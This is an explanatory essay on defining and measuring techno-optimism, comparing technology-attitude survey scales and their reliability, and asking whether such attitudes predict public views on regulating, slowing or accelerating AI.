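# Measuring Techno-Optimism and Testing Whether It Predicts Views on AI Policy

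## What techno-optimism is and which AI policy views it might explain

Techno-optimism is the general belief that technology does, or will do, more good than harm. Philosophers argue over whether this belief is justified. Survey researchers want to know how strongly different people hold it and whether it helps explain their other opinions, including those on artificial intelligence (AI). Some people want governments to regulate AI, some want developers to slow down or pause, and some want them to go faster. These views might come from a person's general attitude to technology or from their beliefs about AI in particular.

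American opinion in 2026 shows why it is not obvious whether techno-optimism predicts views on AI policy. When the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,177 US adult citizens between February 18 and March 1, 62% said technology had affected their own lives positively and 11% said negatively. Yet *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent US surveys with differently worded questions about AI and found more negative answers than positive ones in all five. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a polling operation of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In that poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

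Roser left out polls that use panels anyone can join, because such samples can be badly misleading, and YouGov's panel is of that kind. But the contrast also appears among YouGov's own respondents, so it does not come from mixing two kinds of poll. In YouGov's polling, 72% said computers had good effects on their lives, and 30% said the same of AI. Asked about society as a whole, 29% thought AI's effect was positive and 43% thought it was negative. Social media did worse, at 26% positive and 53% negative, so AI is not the only exception to Americans' general approval of technology. The puzzle may also be largely American. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries.

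General attitudes to technology can still predict attitudes to AI even if people rate AI lower on average. Suppose everyone rated AI exactly three points lower than technology in general on a ten-point scale. The average rating of AI would be much lower, but you could still calculate each person's rating of AI exactly from their rating of technology. Whether techno-optimism explains views on AI depends on which people within a country see AI more favorably than others, and a national average doesn't show that.

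Changes over time are harder to explain by a lasting trait. The share of US adults who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. A stable tendency can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the rise was probably caused by something about AI or what people had heard about it.

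### A belief, a value judgment and a disposition

The philosopher John Danaher tried to give a loosely used word some structure in *Techno-Optimism* (2022). He treats techno-optimism as a stance, a set of beliefs and attitudes to which a person is committed over time. Its core is the view that technology does much to make the good outweigh the bad. The stance can be strong or weak, depending on how far the optimist thinks the good prevails, how certain they are of this, and whether they think technology is enough by itself or merely helps. It can concern the present or the future, and one's own life or humanity at large. Danaher reserves the term for optimism about technology as a whole, so enthusiasm for the cell phone alone does not qualify. *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, a textbook chapter, likewise describes optimists who grant that some technologies have turned out badly.

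Given these distinctions, YouGov's 62% is a poor measure of techno-optimism, because respondents were reporting how technology had already affected their own lives. Someone can be grateful for a pacemaker and still fear future technologies. In the same survey, 41% were very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race.

Philosophers disagree about how much an optimist has to believe. Danaher thinks an optimist must believe that good prevails in the world. He points out that giving everyone an extra ice cream each week would improve a world that is bad on balance, but not enough to make anyone an optimist. On the opposing view, a person who firmly expects technology to make the world much better is a techno-optimist, whatever she thinks of the overall balance of good and bad. This improvement view fits the study of policy opinions better, because decisions about whether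 to promote or restrain technology depend on whether it makes things better or worse. It is also easier to use in surveys, since many respondents have probably never tried to total up the good and bad in the world.

The improvement view needs an amendment for risk. Someone might give a new technology an 80% chance of doing good on balance and a 20% chance of wiping out humankind. If asked whether it will probably do more good than harm, she would truthfully answer yes, and a researcher would count her as an optimist. But she would have good reason to prefer that the technology never arrived. The amended view should consider the whole range of outcomes, weighing each by its likelihood and by how good or bad it would be. With AI, the case is not far-fetched. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human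 survival.

Danaher's analysis also helps distinguish the different things a single optimistic answer can mean. On his account, an argument for techno-optimism needs premises about the facts, which things are valuable, how the facts measure up to those values, and technology's part in the result. Two people may agree on the fact that technology has brought higher incomes and more goods to choose from, but differ in their value judgments because one of them thinks a simple life is better.

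A disposition is a fairly stable tendency in a person that appears across many objects, in this case many technologies. It differs from Danaher's stance, which resembles a policy a person has adopted, because people can have a disposition without ever having thought about the matter. Someone who says "Technology makes life better" might be expressing knowledge of falling child mortality, a taste for convenience, or a habit of liking new things, and a researcher cannot tell which from one reply. Evidence of a disposition has to come from patterns across many questions and over time, and describing those patterns takes some statistics.

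### Five statistical terms

A *scale* is a set of questions whose answers researchers combine into one score. For example, *The Development and Validation of a Measure of General Attitudes Toward Computers* (Reece and Gable, 1982) presents a ten-item scale of students' attitudes to using computers.

A *factor* is an underlying quantity that researchers infer when answers to several questions rise and fall together. Reece and Gable's ten items produced one factor, a general attitude toward computers, while the thirty items in *Development and Validation of a Scale to Measure Attitudes toward Science* (2009) produced five.

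A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together, where 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. *Attitudes Without Objects* (Hepler and Albarracín, 2013) reports a correlation of 0.86 between the scores of 80 students who took the same attitude scale twice, a month apart. Students who scored high the first time mostly did so again.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that is not due to random measurement error. Reece and Gable estimated the reliability of their measure at 0.87, which would mean that about 13% of the variation in students' scores was random error.

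*R²*, or variance explained, is the share of the differences between people on an outcome that a set of predictors explains. Hepler and Albarracín used several personality measures to predict scores on their own scale and explained about 20% of the differences. With a single predictor, *R²* is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in opinion research, explains only 9%.

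### Two hypotheses

The disposition hypothesis is that people bring a general attitude toward technology to their judgment of each new one. The reasoning is that most people encounter a new technology before they know much about it, and what they do hear is mixed, so something in the person must determine which way they lean.

Hepler and Albarracín showed this with an object nobody could have known beforehand. They first measured how favorably people tend to view things in general by averaging their ratings of 16 mostly unrelated items, including architecture, canoes, taxes and taxidermy. In one study, 271 students then read three good and three bad reviews of a microwave oven that did not exist. Students who had rated the 16 items more highly also tended to like the oven more, even after controlling for optimism, extraversion and a range of other traits. The students had all read the same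 reviews, so the reviews cannot explain why some liked the oven more than others did.

This is evidence only that such a mechanism exists. The scale measures a general readiness to like things, not attitudes to technology in particular. Forming an opinion of an oven from six reviews is also very different from deciding whether a government should halt an industry. The idea that resistance lies in the person is nonetheless popular. According to *Technophile attitudes*, a study based on a 2018 survey of 2,002 people in Germany, participants in German public debate attribute disapproval of new technology to personal characteristics, while social scientists look to the setting in which the technology arrives.

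Under the belief hypothesis, people judge AI by what they think it can do, how dangerous they think it is and whom they think it will benefit. Hepler and Albarracín themselves describe this as the prevailing kind of theory, in which an attitude to a thing rests on judgments about that thing. It is plausible for AI because people rate different technologies differently. In YouGov's survey, 77% thought computers had been good for society, compared with 29% for AI. A general stance toward technology cannot by itself explain why the same person would rate two technologies differently.

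Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is one person whose view on AI policy a techno-optimism score would have predicted wrongly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and might join a long line of technological miracles. In the same essay he calls for slowing the improvement of AI models, for reasons specific to AI. He argues that it has advanced drastically fast since roughly the summer of 2026 and that the work of preventing its risks needs time to keep up.

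Beliefs about capability are not sufficient to explain policy views either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, observe that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to overcome every institutional obstacle to changing society. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same and conclude that safety requires slowing the technology down. The belief hypothesis must therefore include beliefs about risk and benefit. Even then, two people with identical forecasts may weigh the outcomes differently.

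Both hypotheses can be true. A disposition may shape people's beliefs about AI, and those beliefs may then shape their policy views, which statisticians call mediation. Hepler and Albarracín note that some belief-based theories already include this indirect role for personality, though they themselves propose a more direct one. If techno-optimism influenced policy views only through beliefs, adding it to a model that already included the right beliefs would not improve the predictions, but it would still partly explain why people held those beliefs.

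A link between techno-optimism and views on AI may also be trivial. In *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, Mansell, Beyer and colleagues report that measures of technological optimism are the best predictors of support for AI, but they dismiss the finding as tautological because it explains why people like one technology by saying that they like technology. Policy views are a harder test, because people can want rules for AI without disliking it.

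### Regulation, slowdown and acceleration

Regulation sets conditions on how people build, sell or use AI. A pause halts some part of its development for a time, and a slowdown limits the pace. Acceleration speeds up development by removing obstacles or adding support. These policies may not fit on a single scale with acceleration at one end, a pause at the other and regulation somewhere between, and a person's place on such a scale may not show how much they like AI.

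Some people support AI and also want it restricted. In a 2023 survey of about 5,460 Toronto residents by Mansell and colleagues, about 61% supported the use of AI in general, and 47% said that its use should be restricted. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents must have held both views, and the true figure is probably higher. The sample was not random, but US data show a similar overlap. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans said that government had done too little to regulate AI. Among those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43% agreed, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

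Rules and speed are also separate questions. A person may want mandatory safety tests but no limit on pace, or may want companies to agree among themselves to halt, without any new law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that combines the two. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles from it. Three concern scrutiny: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators placed inside the companies. The other two are a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself and a broader pacing of the most advanced development. A legislature could enact the scrutiny without the speed limit. The 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly do not all want the same remedy, and some may not want the government to act.

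The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on October 16, 2023 (date from Artefacts of Writing, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited*, 2025). Its title tied the term to a political camp that wants technology to move faster. This makes it difficult to test whether techno-optimism predicts support for acceleration, because if the term meant belonging to that camp, it would do so by definition.

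People can also want AI to develop quickly for reasons unrelated to optimism. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown out of concern that China would gain an advantage, and someone who expected little good from AI could share that concern. In the same AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. At least roughly three in ten must have rated both that important, and a single score running from "against AI" to "for AI" can't sensibly place them.

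## Choosing a scale of general attitudes to technology

Most questionnaires about technology measure whether people like new devices and can use them. Companies, employers and health services want this information to help predict who will adopt a new product. Fewer questionnaires measure what people think technology does to society, which is much closer to techno-optimism. A researcher who wants to explain views on AI policy has to choose between the two kinds, and a scale's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

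The first kind of questionnaire measures technology readiness, a person's inclination to take up and use new technology. Researchers sometimes call this optimism. *Attitudes towards Technology*, a study of older adults and assistive devices for the home, counted people as "technology optimists" only if they were willing to spend money on such a device, change their daily habits for it and alter their home for it, for example by replacing the floor coverings. Someone who thought technology had been very good for humankind but was unwilling to alter their home would not have counted as an optimist.

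### Scales about using technology

The best-known readiness scale is the Technology Readiness Index, which the marketing researcher A. Parasuraman published in 2000. It had 36 items, and researchers have used it in over two dozen countries. Parasuraman and Colby published a shorter version, TRI 2.0, in *An Updated and Streamlined Technology Readiness Index* in 2015, after mobile commerce, social media and cloud computing had become ordinary parts of life.

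TRI 2.0 has 16 items, each answered on a five-point agreement scale. *The Factors Influencing Older Adults’ Decisions Surrounding Adoption of Technology* describes its four parts. Optimism is the belief that technology increases control, flexibility and efficiency, and innovativeness is seeing oneself as a technology pioneer. Discomfort is a tendency to feel overwhelmed by technology, and insecurity is a general skepticism about it or fear of it. Researchers usually average the answers within each part. Some then reverse the scores for discomfort and insecurity and combine all four parts into a single readiness score.

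The optimism part mostly measures whether people think technology makes their own lives easier to run, but one of its items is broader, "New technologies contribute to a better quality of life", and a techno-optimist would agree with that too. A researcher who already has TRI 2.0 data and wants a rough measure of techno-optimism would do better to use the optimism and insecurity parts than the overall score. The overall score also counts whether someone buys gadgets before their friends do, which doesn't show whether they think technology is good for the world.

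Ratchford and Barnhart's Technology Adoption Propensity index (TAP), from 2012, measures something similar with 14 items in four parts: optimism, proficiency, dependence and vulnerability. A typical dependence item is "Technology controls my life more than I control technology," which is about the respondent's own life, though it sounds like social criticism. *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles* (Volosin, Kálnay and colleagues, 2024) used both TRI and TAP with 328 Hungarian adults. It classes what such scales measure as "attitude-like" traits, which are fairly stable but can change with learning and circumstances. Readiness may therefore rise simply because a person gets a smartphone and learns to use it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a lasting disposition.

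The Affinity for Technology Interaction scale (ATI) is more personal still. *A Personal Resource for Technology Interaction*, by Franke, Attig and Wessel, introduces it as a measure of how far people seek out intensive interaction with technical systems. The paper traces this tendency to need for cognition, which is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. A typical item is "I like to occupy myself in greater detail with technical systems." Respondents answer nine items from 1 to 6, and researchers reverse the scores on the three negative items and average all nine. Franke and colleagues tested the scale on more than 1,500 people. *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters* (Schillings, Meissner and colleagues, 2023) cites values of Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability, between 0.83 and 0.92. The ATI does not measure whether people think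 technology does any good, so a security researcher who spends her evenings taking software apart to show how dangerous it is would score near the top.

The psychologist Franz Neyer and colleagues wrote a 12-item German scale of technology commitment with three parts: acceptance of new technology, confidence in one's competence with it, and a sense of control over it. In *Association between mobile work and work ability*, Berling, Jöllenbeck and colleagues (2022) gave the four competence items to employees of a German company in the social insurance sector. One item was "When dealing with modern technology, I am often afraid of failing." Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, for a total between 4 and 20. A high total meant low confidence in their version, so anyone who reuses such data should check the direction of scoring. Berling and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.74 to 0.84.

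An older scale by Edison and Geissler (2003) measures affinity for technology with ten items, including "Technology is my friend." *A Novel Instrument for Measuring Older People's Attitudes Toward Technology (TechPH)* (Anderberg, Eivazzadeh and Sanmartin Berglund, 2019) cites Edison and Geissler's argument that affinity is a general attitude that comes before any reasoned judgment of a particular device, which is the disposition hypothesis applied to consumer products.

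### What happened to a question about society

Anderberg and colleagues also tried to mix personal and social questions in one scale. They wanted a short measure of technophilia, or enthusiasm for technology, that older people could complete easily. They studied seven existing questionnaires, wrote eight items covering the themes they found, and had eight people aged 60 to 82 think aloud while reading them. They then used answers from 374 people aged 65 and over in the Swedish town of Karlskrona, all of whom used the internet or similar technology.

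Six of the eight items formed two factors. Three measured enthusiasm, including "I think it's fun with new technological gadgets," and three measured anxiety, such as the fear of not being able to use new things. The last two items, about technology in general, were that people without the internet are at a real disadvantage and that "Too much technology makes society vulnerable." Each was related to both factors, but only weakly, and the two did not form a factor of their own, so the researchers dropped them.

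In a group of older Swedes, agreement that technology makes society vulnerable averaged 4.10 out of 5. Anderberg and colleagues concluded that people high and low in technophilia shared this view. Enthusiasm for gadgets evidently didn't rule out worry about technology's effects on society, which is a reason not to use gadget scales to measure social judgments. But this was a single item given to one group, and so many people agreed with it that it could hardly have distinguished between them. The result therefore can't show how closely enthusiasm for gadgets and social judgments are related in the general population.

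The six remaining items form an index called TechPH, which is a good measure of ease with devices. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the index's alpha is 0.71. People who called themselves unskilled with a smartphone or tablet averaged 2.38, and those who called themselves very skilled averaged 4.02. Education made no significant difference. A policy researcher would want to know how opinions about society change along the scale, but Anderberg and colleagues had removed the only items that touched on that.

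Some scales fall between the personal and the social. *Exploring perceptions of healthcare technologies enabled by artificial intelligence*, a survey on AI in medicine, included a short measure of trust and faith in technology in general, answered on a seven-point scale. One item was about trusting a technology until it gives reason for doubt. The item covers technology as a whole, but it is about whether devices will work as they should, and a surveillance camera can do that and still be bad for society.

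### Scales about effects on society

US government surveys have asked the public about the effects of science and technology for decades. Researchers, notably the political scientist Jon Miller, have combined the answers into two scores. One covers perceived benefits and includes the statement "Science and technology are making our lives healthier, easier, and more comfortable." The other covers reservations and includes "Science makes our way of life change too fast." Because the scores are separate, a person can score high on both. A single score would put that person in the middle, along with people who have no opinion.

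The World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, includes several of the same statements, with answers on a scale from 1 to 10. It also asks whether, all things considered, the world is better or worse off because of science and technology. This question matches the definition of techno-optimism about as closely as a single question can.

These questions combine science and technology, so a person who admires science and hates smartphones has no good way to answer. Some of the reservations also concern something other than technology. For example, the US surveys and the World Values Survey both include a question about whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. A devout person could agree with that without expecting any harm from technology.

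Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, has a different problem, which is that some of its questions about technology include AI. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) lists the questions from a recent edition, Special Eurobarometer 554. One asks what impact the most recent digital technologies, "including Artificial Intelligence", currently have on society. Another asks whether robots and AI are a good thing for society because they help people do their jobs or household tasks. If a researcher used these answers to predict views on AI policy, attitudes to AI would be part of both the predictor and the outcome. The second question also combines an opinion with a reason for it, so someone who thinks robots are good for society because they do dangerous work would agree with only half the statement and have to decide how to answer.

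The scale with the most direct connection to AI policy measures unease about technology. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) studied whether broad values shape opinions on AI. They surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom had worked in technical fields. They took items on techno-skepticism from earlier studies, revised them after two small pilot surveys, and kept four. One states that new technologies serve profits more than they improve people's lives. The other three are "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies".

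None of the four items mentions AI, and respondents answered them before the questions about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimated a factor behind the items instead of averaging the answers, so answers more closely tied to the factor counted for more. They call the reliability satisfactory, and the items related to the factor in similar ways among the public and the students. The students were less skeptical by about half the typical spread between people, as one would expect of people who had chosen a career in computing.

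The items don't quite match the researchers' description of techno-skeptics as uncomfortable with new technology, cynical about the intentions of those who develop it, and opposed to using it to solve social problems. No item covers solving social problems. People who distrust big companies but have no objection to technology could also agree with the item on profits. The item on discomfort is about the respondent's own feelings and would fit in TechPH.

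All four items are also complaints about technology, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would look techno-skeptical. If the same survey asked whether they supported regulating AI, they would tend to say yes to that too. The two answers would then be correlated even if neither reflected their views on technology. Adding favorable statements about technology helps to detect this, because these people will agree with those as well.

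### The anti-technology scale

Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology* uses a broader scale with three parts, which they described in an article for DC Journal. The part on attitudes to social media covers worries about surveillance, loneliness and politics getting nastier. The second part covers pessimism or optimism about AI. The third covers concerns about modernity, including the views that "modern technology prevents us from living in harmony with nature" and that we have let devices such as smartphones take over our lives.

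The Social Science Research Council's listing dates the paper to 2004, but the authors' article on the study discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The correct date is probably 2024.

Zilinsky and Zeitzoff tested the scale on two diverse samples of Americans and found that its three parts form one general anti-technology orientation. People who are negative about social media also tend to be negative about AI and modern life. This is some of the better evidence that a general disposition exists, since people encounter social media and AI in different ways. But people who were lonelier or more anti-establishment also tended to view technology more negatively, so some of what the three parts share may be discontent with life in general.

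The scale is flawed as a predictor of AI policy views because a third of its subject matter is AI, a problem called item overlap. Someone who fears AI gets a higher anti-technology score partly for that reason, so it would be unsurprising if the score predicted support for regulating AI. A researcher could leave out the AI part, but the score would then rest on one specific technology, social media, and a set of worries about modern life. The researcher would also need to test whether the shorter score works as well as the full one.

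Calling the whole scale "anti-technology" also hides how mixed people's feelings are. In Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's survey, nearly seven in ten Americans agreed that computers and machines can take over tasks too boring for humans, and a slight majority worried that scientists are designing software that could eventually harm humans. At least about a fifth must have held both views. Most respondents scored in the middle of the scale, which can reflect either mild opinions or strong ones that cancel out.

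### Optimism, pessimism and the technical fix

One newer scale measures optimism and pessimism separately. *Attitudes towards technology and their relationship with pro-environmental behaviour* (2024), from ETH Zurich, introduces a 15-item measure of general attitudes towards technology (GATT). Its three parts are techno-optimism, techno-pessimism, and belief in a technical fix, meaning the hope that technology will solve a problem without people having to change how they live. The researchers tested it on three Swiss samples of about 550 people each, and factor analysis supported the three parts.

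The separation mattered for their subject, the environment. People who believed in a technical fix were less willing to change their behavior to protect the environment. Techno-optimists and techno-pessimists were both more willing, because they were more concerned about climate change. If optimism and pessimism were opposite ends of a single dimension, they should not both have predicted greater willingness. A tendency to agree with every statement could produce this pattern, but it would also have pushed the technical-fix result in the positive direction, and that result was negative.

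A survey on AI could go wrong if it treated belief in a technical fix as techno-optimism. Two people may agree that technology does more good than harm but disagree about AI policy. One may oppose rules on AI because she trusts engineers to repair whatever goes wrong, while the other may expect technology to turn out well because he trusts governments to regulate it. Older scales often fail to separate general optimism from belief in a technical fix. *The Environmental Attitudes Inventory* has a part called "Confidence in science and technology", but its first item is about whether technology can solve most environmental problems, which is belief in a technical fix.

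Researchers were still writing their own questions in 2025. A German survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), used new scales of technology's benefits and risks. The researchers tested the items on 105 people before the main survey, and the final version had good statistical fit. But the items concern daily life. One benefit is that "Technology helps me manage my time more effectively", and the risks include stress, distraction and worse conversations in person. The scale therefore belongs with the personal ones, although its negative items go beyond competence to the side effects of using technology. Kerschner and Ehlers (2025), in *Melf & Christian's brief questionnaire on attitudes towards technology*, returned to a questionnaire they had first given to people at an academic conference in 2010. They wanted to know which attitudes to technology prevail among people who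 research and teach sustainability. Repeating old questions makes it possible to see change, but results from such a specialized group reveal little about the public's attitudes.

### Two people whom the scales rank oppositely

Suppose Ingrid loves gadgets, buys each new phone and fixes her neighbors' computers, but thinks technology companies are wrecking public life. Tomas can barely use his old phone. He has read a lot about vaccines and crop yields, and he thinks technology is the main reason people live better than their great-grandparents did.

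TechPH has three enthusiasm items and three anxiety items, each answered from 1 to 5. Ingrid answers 5, 5 and 4 on enthusiasm and 1, 1 and 2 on anxiety. After reversing the anxiety items, her average is 4.7. Tomas answers 1, 3 and 1 on enthusiasm and 5, 5 and 4 on anxiety, so his average is 1.5. (The published index weights the items slightly differently.) By this measure, Ingrid is a technology enthusiast and Tomas is close to a technophobe.

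Ingrid and Tomas then answer the four techno-skepticism items, also from 1 to 5. Ingrid strongly agrees with the items about profits and about where technology is leading, and mostly agrees that it is dangerous and unmanageable. But she feels no discomfort, so her answers are 5, 5, 4 and 1, which average 3.75. Tomas answers 2, 2, 1 and 4, which average 2.25, so Ingrid is the more skeptical of the two on this scale. If the researcher drops the item on discomfort, the gap between them doubles from 1.5 points to 3, because that item is the only one that measures how they feel when they use a phone.

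Personal and social attitudes to technology are probably moderately correlated, and Ingrid and Tomas are exceptions. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' study, computing students, who are among the people most at home with technology, were less techno-skeptical than the public. They were also younger and richer, which may explain part of the difference. But a researcher who uses a readiness scale to measure techno-optimism will misclassify the exceptions, which are more common when the correlation is weaker.

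Questions about technology's effects on society seem more relevant to AI policy than questions about people's own use of technology, because a law on AI is meant to change what AI does to everyone, including people who never use it. Someone who struggles with his phone won't necessarily oppose AI research, and someone who enjoys AI products may still want strict rules for them. But the closer a question comes to "Is technology out of control?", the less interesting it is that people who say yes want governments to control it. The statement "Technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" comes rather close, given that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues went on to ask whether AI should be "carefully managed".

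Readiness scales are still useful in a policy survey for checking rival explanations. If techno-optimists favor faster AI development, they may do so because they expect good results, or because people who are at ease with computers tend both to praise technology and to find AI unthreatening. Measuring ease with technology separately lets a researcher compare people who are equally at ease but differ in their optimism. Readiness scales also suit questions about whether people would use AI themselves. In Volosin and colleagues' Hungarian sample, people with more positive general attitudes to technology were keener to adopt self-driving cars.

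### How much reliability to ask for

The personal scales often look more reliable than the social ones, and a researcher might be tempted to choose by that number. But alpha depends heavily on how many items a scale has. If all items have the same spread, the formula is

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. The three enthusiasm items in TechPH have an alpha of 0.72, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46. The nine items of ATI, with an alpha between 0.83 and 0.92, imply an average correlation between about 0.35 and 0.56. So the ATI items are not clearly more closely related than the TechPH items. There are just three times as many of them. Nine items as closely related as TechPH's three would have an alpha of about 0.89.

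By the same formula, the full index would have an alpha of about 0.84 if all six TechPH items were as closely related as the three on enthusiasm. Its actual alpha is 0.71, slightly lower than for the enthusiasm items alone. Anxiety is not simply the reverse of enthusiasm, so adding the three anxiety items did not improve reliability. That is a good reason to report optimism and skepticism as separate scores.

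Higher reliability helps less than it might seem. Random error weakens a scale's correlations with other variables, multiplying them by the square root of the scale's reliability. If techno-optimism had a true correlation of 0.40 with a perfectly measured policy view, the observed correlation would be about 0.33 using a scale with a reliability of 0.70, and about 0.38 using one with a reliability of 0.90. Going from four items to nine or more might raise reliability that much. A highly reliable scale could still miss the relationship altogether if it measured affinity for gadgets instead of techno-optimism.

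### A choice for a policy survey

A scale for predicting views on AI policy should measure views of technology's effects on society and contain no items about AI. It should have separate scores for favorable and unfavorable statements. It should also be short, because survey firms charge by the minute and respondents get bored. No existing scale fully meets all of these conditions.

| Scale | Format and reliability | What it measures | Use in a survey on AI policy |
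|---|---|---|---|
| TRI 2.0 | 16 items, answers 1–5, four parts | Readiness to use technology, with a few social items | Optimism and insecurity parts only, if the data already exist |
| TAP | 14 items, four parts | Readiness to adopt technology | Little reason to prefer it to TRI 2.0 |
| ATI | 9 items, answers 1–6; alpha 0.83–0.92 | Enjoyment of working with technical systems | Good as a control |
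| Neyer technology commitment | 12 items, three parts; alpha 0.74–0.84 for the competence part | Acceptance, competence and control | Competence part as a control |
| TechPH | 6 items, answers 1–5; alpha 0.71 | Enthusiasm and anxiety about devices | Control in surveys of older people |
| Edison and Geissler | 10 items | Affinity for technology | Newer scales do the same job |
| US science surveys | Statements to agree or disagree with, two scores | Benefits and reservations about science and technology | Good, but leave out the item on faith |
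| World Values Survey | Single questions, answers 1–10 | Effects of science and technology on life and the world | Good for techno-optimism |
| Special Eurobarometer 554 | Single questions | Effects of digital technology, robots and AI | Unsuitable as a predictor, because it names AI |
| Techno-skepticism items | 4 items; reliability "satisfactory" | Distrust, worry and discomfort | Good for techno-skepticism |
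| Anti-technology scale | Three parts, one general score | Social media, AI and modernity | Only without the AI part, after fresh testing |
| GATT | 15 items, three parts | Optimism, pessimism and belief in a technical fix | Best if there is room for it |

GATT is the best choice for a survey with room for 15 items because it is the only candidate that measures the expectation of good results separately from belief in a technical fix. It is particularly suitable in Switzerland, where it was tested. Researchers elsewhere would have to test it again first, since a scale can work differently in another language.

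Most policy surveys have room for fewer questions. A reasonable short set starts with three from the World Values Survey: whether science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable; whether they will bring more opportunities for the next generation; and whether the world is better off because of them. These give a techno-optimism score that can be compared across many countries. The four techno-skepticism items give a second score, which can be compared with O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' results. A four-item short form of ATI can control for personal affinity. Most people could answer these eleven questions in about two minutes.

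Two scores also help with respondents who expect technology to do good but see a serious risk of catastrophe. They can say that the world is better off because of technology and also that they are worried about where it is leading, and averaging those answers into a single score would make them look lukewarm.

The three optimism questions are the weaker half of this set. They were not designed as a techno-optimism scale, and they cover science and technology together. A researcher can measure the effect of this combined wording by giving a random half of the respondents the same questions with the word "science" removed. It is also worth repeating the analysis without the discomfort item, so that people like Tomas don't count as skeptics because they have trouble using their phones.

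## Checking that the scale measures a distinct disposition

Researchers can average answers to any set of questions about technology into a score, even if the questions have nothing in common. The score may also measure something that has little to do with technology, such as a cheerful temperament or a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Discriminant validity is evidence that a scale measures something different from related traits and attitudes. Without it, a researcher might report that techno-optimism predicts views on AI policy when the real predictor was cheerfulness, party loyalty or dislike of AI in particular.

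### One factor or several

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many factors underlie a set of answers. They can group items by how the answers correlate (exploratory analysis) or propose a grouping beforehand and check how well it fits (confirmatory analysis). Both methods give each item a loading on each factor, a number that usually lies between −1 and 1 and shows how closely answers to the item follow that factor.

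Favorable and unfavorable statements about technology usually form two factors. In the German pre-test for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, which had only 105 participants, the items on the benefits of technology in daily life loaded at 0.78 to 0.83 on one factor, and the items on its risks loaded at 0.58 to 0.79 on another. The two groups separated very clearly, since no item loaded as high as 0.1 on the other group's factor.

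Statements about society split in the same way. Bann and Schwerin (2004), in *Public Knowledge and Attitudes Scale Construction*, analyzed the US government's science surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001, which had about 5,500 respondents in all. Four statements about the promise of science formed one factor, and three reservations formed another. The worst-fitting reservation was "It is not important for me to know about science in my daily life." Bann and Schwerin point out that it expresses a lack of interest in science more than opposition to it.

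Finding two factors doesn't rule out a general attitude behind both. If the factors are correlated, a broader factor may explain the correlation, as with the three parts of Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's anti-technology scale.

### Opposite ends or separate dimensions

Finding two factors is not enough to show that optimism and skepticism are separate dimensions, with a person able to be high or low on both, but the content of the questions sometimes makes this plausible. A paper published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences used World Values Survey answers from 81,000 people in 54 countries to measure optimism about whether science and technology can improve society separately from reservations about traditional values and the speed of change. Someone can think, without contradiction, that technology improves life and that it changes life too fast.

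Psychologists also disagree about whether attitudes to AI fall on a single dimension. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, argue that acceptance and fear are opposite ends of one spectrum, and they built a 12-item scale that gives a single score. Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found that separate positive and negative factors fitted their scale. In *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, a one-factor model did not adequately fit 332 people's answers to a Polish version of Stein and colleagues' scale.

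However, agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with statements regardless of their content, can make opposites look like separate dimensions. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that this tendency strengthens positive correlations between items and weakens negative ones.

Suppose that answers to a statement praising technology and a statement condemning it would correlate at −0.60 if they reflected only people's opinions. If some people agree more readily than others, and this tendency accounts for a fifth of the variance in answers to each statement, the correlation weakens to −0.28. The same tendency raises the correlation between two statements of praise from 0.60 to 0.68. The favorable statements then seem to belong together and to have little to do with the unfavorable ones, even though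 people's opinions differ only along a single dimension from praise to condemnation.

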